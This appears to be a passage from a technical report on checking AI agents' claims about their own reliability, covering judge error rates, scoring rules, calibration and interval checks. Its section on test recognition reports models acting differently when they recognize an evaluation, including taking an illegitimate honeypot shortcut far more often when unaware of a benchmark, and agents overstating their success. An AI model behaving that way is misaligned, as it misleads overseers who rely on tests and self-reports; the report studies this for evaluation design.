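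The error rates in this example are realistic for a good judge. FaithDetector, a system that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, caught 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful ones. In that test, 91% of its flags were right, but the figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. If only 1% had been, about 28% of its flags would have been right. A judge's accuracy on a test set with many violations is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its flags where violations are rare.

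Some judges are too inaccurate for a correction to be useful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of their model judge's verdicts by hand. The judge had found support in the log for 67% of the claims, while the human coding found it for 36%. The judge missed 37 of the 63 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 7 of the 36 supported ones. The correction divides by s − f, the share of unsupported claims caught minus the share of supported claims wrongly flagged. Here that is only about 0.22, so any error in the numerator would grow more than fourfold. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported the judge's overall figure, 35.3% of claims unsupported, but drew no conclusions from it.

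Asking the same judge again does not reveal whether it is consistently too lenient. That requires comparing its verdicts with a stronger source. Smyth and colleagues obtained eight verdicts on each of OverclaimBench's 774 incomplete runs, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases. Chance variation therefore had little effect on the results, but a judge that is consistently too lenient would also repeat its verdicts.

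The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the checked sample and in the full set. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that model judges can rely on confident closing language. Such a judge might miss more violations by an agent that writes confident reports, and an error rate estimated on another agent would not correct for this. Mistakes in the recorded outcomes also limit how well even a good forecast can score.

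### When the system recognizes the test

A hidden test or an accurate log shows only what a system did on that occasion. If the system behaved differently because it recognized the test, the outcome may be the wrong one for scoring a claim about ordinary use. Better judging cannot fix this, because the behavior itself was different.

OpenAI has stated that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced alignment test results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal states. An automated judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in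 which direction. Without that estimate, an evaluator cannot adjust the measured rates.

An experiment that peralice published in November 2026 measured how models' behaviour changed when they were told they were in a benchmark. It used a honeypot, a task containing a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with the added line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 had forecast a rate of 30% for itself, the forecast would have looked accurate without the line and far too high with it.

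The result comes from a single honeypot, which peralice describes as very obvious, and from one line, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so the finding may not extend far beyond recognizable traps. The line also told the model that it was in a test. The model may already have suspected this in some of the runs without the line, in which case the rate in real use could also differ from 34%.

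Models do not always behave better when they recognize a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the violation rate in a test is a lower bound on the rate in use. Smyth and colleagues say their rates would be a lower bound if models overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching.

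As a precaution, evaluators can run the same task with and without a line about testing and report both rates. A large difference shows that the outcome depends on whether the model takes the task to be a test, but a small one does not rule out that it did so in both versions. Evaluators can also take outcomes from real sessions, as Zhang did, but those sessions usually have no hidden tests or planted defects, so they have to rely more on logs and judges.

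*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries a compromise by building tests that continue real coding sessions. The researchers started from 100 SWE-chat sessions and ran 900 tests on three models. The tests were about as realistic as the original sessions for nearly every combination of model and test design, though one combination involving DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 5.5 percentage points lower. The comparison used only 10 sessions per combination, so it could have missed moderate differences. A model might also notice a cue that the realism measure did not capture.

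## Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score and the log score give an agent no reason to exaggerate its chance of success, and a short calculation shows why.

### The Brier score

Suppose an agent's true chance of completing a task is p, and it states the probability r. With probability p it succeeds, and the penalty is (1 − r)². Otherwise it fails, and the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

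p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever the agent states, while (r − p)² is zero if the agent states its true chance and positive otherwise. Only the true chance therefore gets the lowest expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9.

Small exaggerations add very little to the expected penalty, because the increase is the square of the error. Stating 0.75 when the true probability is 0.7 adds only 0.0025, while chance typically moves the average penalty over 100 such tasks by about 0.02. A hundred cases can therefore reveal gross overconfidence, but usually not an error of five percentage points.

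*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) describes all strictly proper rules. Subject to a technical condition, a rule is strictly proper exactly when an honest forecaster's expected score, where higher is better, is a strictly convex function of the true probability. For the Brier score, that function is −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve. Every other strictly convex function gives another strictly proper rule, so an evaluator has many to choose from.

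A common alternative is to count how often the agent's stated probability was on the right side of 50%. Gneiting and Raftery class this method as proper but not strictly proper. An agent with a 70% chance of success gets the same score whether it states 51% or 99%.

### The log score

The log score is −ln(r) if the agent succeeds and −ln(1 − r) if it fails, so the expected penalty is

−p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

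The slope of this expression as r changes is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)). It is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the penalty is lowest at r = p and the log score is also strictly proper. The two scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. For an agent whose true chance is 70%, the expected penalties are:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
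| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 100% | 0.300 | infinite |

Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference through the decisions a probability might inform. For example, an engineer might merge a change without review only if its chance of working is above some threshold, which depends on how much harm a bad merge would do. A proper score in effect adds up the losses from using the stated probability at every threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold q by 1 / (q(1 − q)), which is about 5 times as large at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%.

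The log score is suitable for claims about rare events because it penalizes understating a small risk more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data in 1 session out of 100 but states a chance of 1 in 10,000. The understatement raises its expected Brier score by only 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.0100, but raises its expected log score by about 65%, from 0.056 to 0.092.

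The same sensitivity causes trouble when agents state 0% or 100%. One failure after a claim of 100% makes the average log score infinite, however good the other claims were. An evaluator can cap the claims, but the result then depends on the cap. The failure scores 4.6 if 100% counts as 99%, and 6.9 if it counts as 99.9%. A success that a judge wrongly records as a failure can also dominate the average. For claims of success, the Brier score is the safer default, because no single case can score more than 1. Evaluators who need the log score should choose the cap before seeing any outcomes.

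The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each succeed on 50 tasks out of 100. The first states 80% for 50 tasks, of which 40 succeed, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 succeed. The second states 100% for 15 tasks, which all succeed, 0% for another 15, which all fail, and 50% for the remaining 70, of which 35 succeed. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.175) and the second has the better log score (0.485 against 0.500). Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the ranking of two calibrated forecasters can reverse even when neither score can become infinite. The main score is therefore also worth naming in advance.

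### Splitting the Brier score

A single average does not show whether an agent's numbers were too high or whether it could not tell its good work from its bad. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the Brier score into three parts that answer this. The evaluator first groups the cases by stated probability. If group k contains n_k of the N cases, r_k is its stated probability, f_k is the share of it that succeeded, and f is the base rate, then

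Brier score = Σ n_k(r_k − f_k)² / N − Σ n_k(f_k − f)² / N + f(1 − f).

The first sum is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the probability the agent stated and each group's success rate. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the base rate. It is subtracted because an agent that separates likely successes from likely failures deserves a lower (better) score. The last term, the base-rate uncertainty, is the score an agent would get by stating the base rate every time, and it depends only on the outcomes.

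For GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 successes in 100 tasks, the uncertainty is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The table compares five invented sets of claims about 100 such tasks. Its last column gives AUROC, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Claims about the 100 tasks | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% for every task | 0.144 | 0 | 0.372 | 0.5 |
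| 35% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 60% for 50 tasks (30 succeed), 10% for 50 (5 succeed) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.165 | 0.77 |
| The same two groups, but claiming 95% and 70% | 0.241 | 0.0625 | 0.406 | 0.77 |
| 100% for 60 random tasks, 0% for the other 40 | 0.303 | 0 | 0.530 | 0.5 |

The agent that claims 60% and 10% is as well calibrated as the one that always claims 35%, and its better score comes entirely from discrimination. The agent that claims 95% and 70% discriminates equally well but scores worse than one that always claims 73%. The last agent makes the sharpest claims in the table but has the worst score, because those claims are unrelated to the outcomes.

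Miscalibration like that in the fourth row is easy to correct. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting cases into bins and then labeling each bin with a probability. Changing the label "95%" to 60% and "70%" to 10% lowers the score from 0.406 to 0.165. The agent that always says 73% has put every task in one bin, so relabeling cannot make it score better than the base rate.

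This repair uses success rates that nobody knows until the test is over. Foster and Hart prove that an evaluator can also make the repair as the work proceeds, by replacing each claim with the agent's success rate on the earlier occasions when it made the same claim. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the sequence of outcomes. For example, when an agent says "92%", an engineer could instead use the rate at which it succeeded after earlier claims of 92%.

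The decomposition needs reasonably large groups. If an agent gives 100 different probabilities for 100 tasks, every group has one member and a success rate of 0% or 100%, so the agent's resolution comes out as perfect. Any small sample has a milder version of this problem. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that decomposing an observed score overestimates what recalibration could achieve. A fairer test is to fit the new labels on some tasks and score them on others.

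Evaluators sometimes report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, such as the base rate. In the table, the agent that always claims 73% has a skill score of −0.63, and the one that claims 60% and 10% has a skill score of 0.27. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They also warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases, since some sets are easier to predict.

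### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and AUROC

A reliability diagram plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists make one. They ask someone for a series of forecasts, such as the chance of winning the current hand of bridge, and sort them into ten bins from 0–10% to 90–100%. They then plot the share of hands won in each bin against the bin's midpoint. The points lie near the diagonal if the forecaster is well calibrated and below it if the forecaster is overconfident.

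In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It gave itself at least a 50% chance on every conjecture and solved 9 of them.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average claim | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
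| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

Every point on this model's diagram would lie far below the diagonal, although the last point is based on a single conjecture. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time and almost four times the 0.093 for stating the base rate. Grouped by the five bands, its calibration error is about 0.267 and its resolution only 0.010. If the stated probability for each band had matched the observed frequency, the score would have been about 0.083, a modest improvement on the base rate.

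Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between the mean claim and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a study of whether agents recognize tasks they cannot complete, gives the usual ten-bin version:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin k / all cases) × |success rate in bin k − mean claim in bin k|.

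For the conjectures, the five bands give an ECE of 0.51. The average claim exceeds the success rate in every band. When all the errors are in the same direction, ECE equals the difference between the overall average claim (61.7%) and the overall success rate (10.3%), so it adds no information to those two figures.

ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose an agent states 62% for 50 tasks, of which 40 succeed, and 68% for another 50, of which 25 succeed. With ten bins, all the claims fall in the bin from 60% to 70%. The average claim and the success rate are both 65%, so the ECE is zero, even though the agent was more confident about the tasks it was worse at. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the ECE is 0.18. In small samples, however, narrow bins can overstate miscalibration. If 100 claims are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated agent will typically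 have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bins and the number of claims in each.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The conjecture study's AUROC was 0.714, so if we pair each solved conjecture with each unsolved one, the model gave the solved conjecture the higher probability in about 71% of pairs, again counting ties as half.

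AUROC uses only the order of the claims, so it stays the same if an agent halves every probability. It is useful to an engineer who can review ten changes a day and wants to start with the ones most likely to fail, but not to one who merges every change the agent rates above 90%, because that engineer needs to know how often those changes work.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, show why a forecaster without knowledge has to randomize to be sure of good calibration. In their game, Nature picks a sequence of events and the forecaster picks a forecasting method. Nature can always win unless the method is randomized. For example, it can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and not happen otherwise, so that the forecasts are badly wrong at every level.

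Such a method corrects itself against past outcomes, so an agent that answers in separate sessions and never learns the results can't use it. A monitoring system that adjusts an agent's claims after each result could use it, but the system's good calibration would then be weak evidence of the agent's own.

Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, because a forecaster can remove calibration error by randomizing but can't create resolution that way. If every event is an independent coin toss, no forecaster can achieve a Brier score better than 0.25 in the long run.

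### Coding agents before, during and after the work

The 73% claimed by GPT-5.2-Codex against the 35% it achieved is one result from a larger comparison. Kaddour and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22% of the same 100 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%. For each model, they asked for a probability of success at several points:

- before the work, from an agent that had only the code and the task description;
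- during the work, from an agent that saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps;
- after the work, from an agent that reviewed the finished change;
- after the work again, from an agent whose instructions were to look for bugs before giving a number.

The results before and after the work were as follows. Overconfidence is the average claim minus the success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | When asked | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
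|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
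| | After, looking for bugs | 20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the model would have gotten by stating its base rate every time (0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude). GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished work scored 0.40, which is worse than the 0.372 it would have gotten by stating 73% every time. Its estimates varied from task to task, but the variation carried so little information that it made the score worse.

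For all three models, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made in an ordinary review of the finished change. With 100 tasks the ranges are wide (0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after for GPT-5.2-Codex), and no single difference is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a browser feature a 45% chance of success before the work because the exact name of a setting was hard to determine. The reviewer then gave the finished change 82% because it looked sound, but the change failed.

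Average confidence fell during the work. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. Its true success rate was 27%, so the average must have matched it at some point in the second half. The match was a coincidence, because estimates fell for successful and failed attempts alike, and Claude's AUROC was only 0.52 at both the halfway and three-quarter points. GPT-5.2-Codex's average also fell, from 67% to 47%, and its AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

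Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. Among changes that failed, the share rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. For example, one reviewer gave a failed one-line fix for a library catalog an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. Reviews with this instruction cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 without it.

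Lowering an overconfident agent's probabilities improves its calibration even if the agent has found no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the size of the drop on changes that worked and changes that failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex the drops were about the same (11 points on changes that worked and 12 on those that failed), so the search for bugs had provided no useful information. For Claude the drops were 8 and 16 points, and for Gemini 5 and 18. The larger drops on failed changes suggest that these two agents were detecting faults, but the differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.09 and 0.18).

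Recalibration improved GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration more than having it search for bugs did, and needed no further reviews. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, reduced the ECE of its ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-seeking reviews. But Platt scaling can't improve how the model ranks the changes. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates are probably all fairly close to 35%, and their Brier score can't be far below 0.2275. An engineer would learn that the model's "92%" means something like 40%, but still wouldn't know which changes to reject.

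Asking several models did not solve the problem either. Before the work, all three agreed on whether a task would succeed (taking 50% as the dividing line) in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the reviewers looked for bugs, agreement fell to 44%, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Taking the lower of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from before and after the work reduced its ECE to 0.32, slightly worse than the ECE from looking for bugs.

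### Other tasks and newer models

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the same overconfidence on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most had an AUROC above chance. More capable models did not consistently do better, and only the Claude family showed a trend toward less overconfidence and higher AUROC as capability increased.

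In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts in turn and could see how its earlier attempts had turned out. Each contract paid $1 for a working program and cost $1 for a faulty one, and the model could solve the tasks half the time. GPT-4.1's predictions barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made money. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognizing which tasks it could do.

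For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call in 499 software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. These results seem to conflict with those of Kaddour and colleagues, who saw confidence fall, possibly because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues showed a partial record to a separate agent. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, so the cause is uncertain.

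More recent results suggest that overconfidence has shrunk in some settings. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 with two 9-billion-parameter models on tasks such as configuring a server from the command line. Each model read the task description and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. They then ran up to 32 attempts at each task to compare each averaged estimate with the success rate on the same task. For example, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success on a task involving a login service. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

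Over a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the first set was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Part of this advantage comes from its higher success rate rather than from self-knowledge. GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time, so always stating that base rate would have scored 0.20, slightly better than its own estimates did. The same strategy would have scored about 0.25 for Tmax-9B, which succeeded 55% of the time. Base rates account for about half of the difference between those two models' scores.

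The conjecture study from November 2026 shows that newer models can still be badly overconfident on problems at the edge of their ability. These studies cannot be used to infer a trend because their tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always stated 75% confidence would look well calibrated on the easier terminal tasks and extremely overconfident on open conjectures.

### Claims repeated during one task

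An agent that states its chance of success after every step produces many claims about one outcome. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score for this case. The evaluator scores every claim against the final outcome y and takes a weighted average:

TPS = w₁S(r₁, y) + w₂S(r₂, y) + … + w_T S(r_T, y).

Here r_t is the claim at step t of T, S is a strictly proper rule such as the Brier or log score, and the weights w_t are positive and sum to 1. Raghu and colleagues count higher scores as better, but the formula works equally well with penalties. Their default weights, w_t = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1)), give more weight to early claims, made while there is still time to intervene.

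With four steps, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If an agent states 80%, 70%, 40% and 20% and then fails, its Brier penalties are 0.64, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04, and their weighted average is 0.44. If the agent had dropped to 40% one step earlier, stating 80%, 40%, 40% and 20%, the weighted average would be 0.34.

The score is strictly proper because each claim has its own term. At every step, the agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success given everything that has happened so far. That chance can rise after a passed test and fall after a mistake. The proof holds even though the claims in a run depend on each other.

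Scoring only the average of an agent's claims can reward exaggeration. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of success at the first step, and a successful test raises it to 90% at the second. An honest agent's claims average 70%, which gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.13. If the agent states 100% at the second step instead, the average rises to 75% and the expected penalty falls to 0.11. Scoring only the last claim does not reward exaggeration, but it leaves the earlier claims unchecked.

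Raghu and colleagues prove their theorem for a fixed number of steps. When runs differ in length, the score can reward an agent for misstating its chance of success. Suppose each claim in a run has equal weight, and an agent with an even chance of success either succeeds in 10 steps or fails after 30. Its first claim makes up a tenth of the score if it succeeds and a thirtieth if it fails, so it scores best by first claiming a 75% chance of success instead of 50%. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the weight of each step number in advance, up to the maximum length, and giving no penalty for steps left unused when a run finishes.

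Some runs also stop before anyone knows the outcome. If the claim was about success within a step limit, a run that reaches the limit has failed, and the evaluator can score it normally. If the claim was about eventual success, the evaluator can restart the task several times from where it stopped, estimate the chance that it would have succeeded, and use that estimate to weight the scores for success and failure. Counting these unfinished runs as failures is simpler, but it gives agents a reason to understate their probability of eventual success.

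Dropping the unfinished runs can also bias the result. In a test on WebShop, a simulated online store, 163 runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. The unfinished runs were about three times as long, which suggests their tasks were harder, yet the agent's average confidence in them was almost the same. Counting them as failures lowered the average log penalty from 0.82 to 0.66. Raghu and colleagues stress that this improvement comes from the evaluation method, not from better performance. They left out another 192 runs that ended because the agent's output was malformed, since malformed output is probably related to whether the agent would have succeeded.

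The same study shows that AUROC reveals little about the size of the stated probabilities. On 201 customer-service tasks, the model Gemma 4 31B mostly stated probabilities of 90%, 95% or 100%. Correcting these probabilities with Platt scaling changed the AUROC by only 0.01, but it moved the log version of the Trajectory Proper Score from 5.66 worse than the base rate to 0.008 better. The corrected claims therefore carried almost no useful information beyond the base rate.

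A score for discrimination within a run should be compared with the score from the step number alone, because long runs fail more often and an agent's confidence may simply follow the step count. Hathidara tested two agents on tasks in a simulated household, before any training in self-assessment. Among attempts at the same task, the agents' step-by-step confidence had an AUROC of about 0.65, while the step number alone gave 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other.

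The claims in a run share an outcome, so an evaluator estimating the uncertainty of a score should resample whole tasks instead of single claims. Suvarna and colleagues did this with their repeated attempts.

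## Checking interval claims

The claim "I break this rule in 1% to 3% of sessions, with 95% confidence" means that, as far as the agent can tell, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in that range. By convention, the other 5% is split into a 2.5% chance that the rate is below 1% and a 2.5% chance that it is above 3%.

The obvious check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, but it rewards vague claims. Suppose an agent gives 95% intervals for how often it follows each of 20 rules. It could claim "0% to 100%" for 19 of them and "99% to 100%" for one that it breaks in 5% of sessions. Its coverage would be exactly 95%, matching its stated confidence, even though 19 of its claims are uninformative and the other is false.

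### The interval score

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler described in 1972, charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u at confidence level 1 − α, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value lies outside the interval).

Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so each percentage point of a miss adds 40 to the score. If an agent claims a failure rate of 1% to 3% and the true rate is 5%, the interval is 2 percentage points wide and misses by 2, so the score is 2 + 40 × 2 = 82. The claim "1% to 6%" contains the true rate and scores 5. The claim "0% to 100%" scores 100, so the narrow interval that missed did only slightly better than one that gives no information. The agent that gamed its coverage would average 283.

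The factor 2/α makes the score proper, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its interval honestly. At 95% confidence the factor is 40, so raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by about 40 whenever the true rate lies above it. This is worth doing only while the chance of a higher rate exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the agent does best by leaving a 2.5% chance on each side, as a 95% interval should. The factor is 20 at 90% confidence and 200 at 99%, so scores at different levels are not comparable.

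The score also depends on whether the evaluator uses percentage points or logarithms. Suppose an agent claims that it deletes customer data in 0.01% to 0.02% of sessions, and the true rate is 0.1%, five times its upper limit. In percentage points, this claim scores about 3.2, which is better than the correct claim of "1% to 6%", which scores 5. If the evaluator first takes base-10 logarithms of all the rates, misses are measured as ratios, and the scores become 28.3 for the false claim and 0.8 for the correct one. Logarithms are usually better when rates differ by large factors, but zero has no logarithm, so the evaluator has to set a lowest allowed value in advance.

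### Counting the misses

With 20 intervals at 95% confidence, an honest agent should miss about once. The table compares the probability of various numbers of misses when the claim is honest with the probability when the intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time.

| Misses out of 20 | True coverage 95% | True coverage 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 93% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 79% |
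| 4 or more | 1.6% | 59% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 37% |

Five misses are strong evidence against the claim, but fewer than five are only weak evidence for it, because an agent with 80% coverage would have that few 63% of the time.

Bank regulators have the same difficulty, even with much more data. Banks report a "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of trading days, and regulators use it to set how much capital a bank must hold. *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (Kupiec, 1995) proposed comparing the number of days with larger losses to the number expected. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) describes how often this test catches a bank that understates its risk. If a bank exceeds its reported loss on 3% of days, the test detects the problem 65% of the time with one year of daily results and a threshold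 of 8 large losses. With two years of results, it does so roughly 90% of the time.

### Misses that cluster

The probabilities in the table assume that misses are independent. Suppose instead that the 20 intervals cover four code repositories, five for each, and that the five intervals for a repository always hold or miss together. The 20 intervals then provide little more evidence than four independent ones. A single misjudged repository produces five misses, so even if every interval has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of five or more misses is about 19% instead of 0.3%.

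Clustering is also a fault in itself. Christoffersen (1998) objected in *Evaluating interval forecasts* that most earlier work tested only overall coverage, even when the size of forecast errors plainly changed over time. A bank that always reports the same value at risk could have the right number of large losses over a year but have them all in one turbulent month. Campbell notes that four such losses in a row may be more worrying than eight spread evenly over a longer period. The regulators' rule at the time would not have penalized the run of four, because it allowed four such losses in 250 days.

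Christoffersen's test compares how often a miss follows another miss with how often one follows a hit. Suppose an agent gives 100 intervals for how long its jobs will take and misses five times, which matches its claim of 95% coverage. If the five misses come in a row mid-series, four of the five intervals that follow a miss are also misses (80%), compared with one of the 94 that follow a hit (about 1%). Five misses placed at random among 100 intervals would all be consecutive less than once in 700,000 tries. Perhaps a software update slowed the machine, and the agent did not adjust its intervals until several jobs later.

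This version of the test covers only consecutive cases. An agent's misses may instead cluster by task type or programming language, so the evaluator should also compare miss rates between groups chosen in advance. When the groups are small, exact probabilities are safer than the large-sample approximations in the original tests. Wallis (2001) recast those tests as comparisons of counts in a table and examined their exact distributions in small samples.

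### When the true value is itself an estimate

An evaluator can only estimate an agent's violation rate from a sample of sessions, so an observed rate outside the claimed interval doesn't prove the claim wrong. Suppose an agent claims a rate of 1% to 3%, and the evaluator finds violations in 8 of 200 sessions, or 4%. An agent with a true rate of 3% would have 8 or more violations in 200 sessions about a quarter of the time, so the claim may well be right.

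Treating such estimates as the truth makes honest agents look overconfident. Suppose an agent's honest 95% interval is 6% to 14%. With a true rate near 10%, an estimate from 200 sessions has a standard error of about 2 points, which is as large as the agent's own uncertainty. If h is half the width of the interval and s is the standard error of the estimate, then, when both errors are roughly normal,

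apparent coverage = P(|Z| < h / √((h/1.96)² + s²)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Here the estimate would fall inside the interval only about 83% of the time. With 2,000 sessions the figure would be about 94%.

As a rule of thumb, a standard error of one-sixth of h lowers apparent coverage by only about one percentage point. Getting a standard error that small for the claim of 1% to 3% would take about 7,000 sessions, which few evaluators can run.

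Asking for an interval on the number of violations in the 200 sessions usually takes less work. The evaluator can then count the true value exactly, apart from any mistakes in judging the sessions. The agent has to allow for chance, and should be told the number of sessions before it answers. Even if its violation rate were known to be exactly 2%, it should claim about 1 to 8 violations. With few sessions, however, chance accounts for most of the interval's width, so an agent with an accurate estimate of its violation rate scores little better than one with a rough estimate.

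If the agent has already claimed a range for its violation rate, the evaluator can compare that range with a 95% interval calculated from the sessions. For 8 violations in 200 sessions, the interval is about 1.7% to 7.7%. This overlaps the agent's range but extends beyond it, so the result is undecided. For 16 violations, the interval is roughly 5% to 13%, which contradicts the claim. Undecided cases belong in a separate column, like the disputed reports that reviewers cannot resolve.

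### Intervals for facts and news

Most studies of language models' intervals use questions about the outside world. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used FermiEval, a set of rough-estimation questions from Science Olympiad competitions. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is about 10¹³. Three small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave a lowest and a highest power of ten for each of 500 test questions. Their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average.

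Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed the coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time when it was prompted for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons as if the range of possible answers were narrower than it is, so its 99% interval covers 99% of that narrower range.

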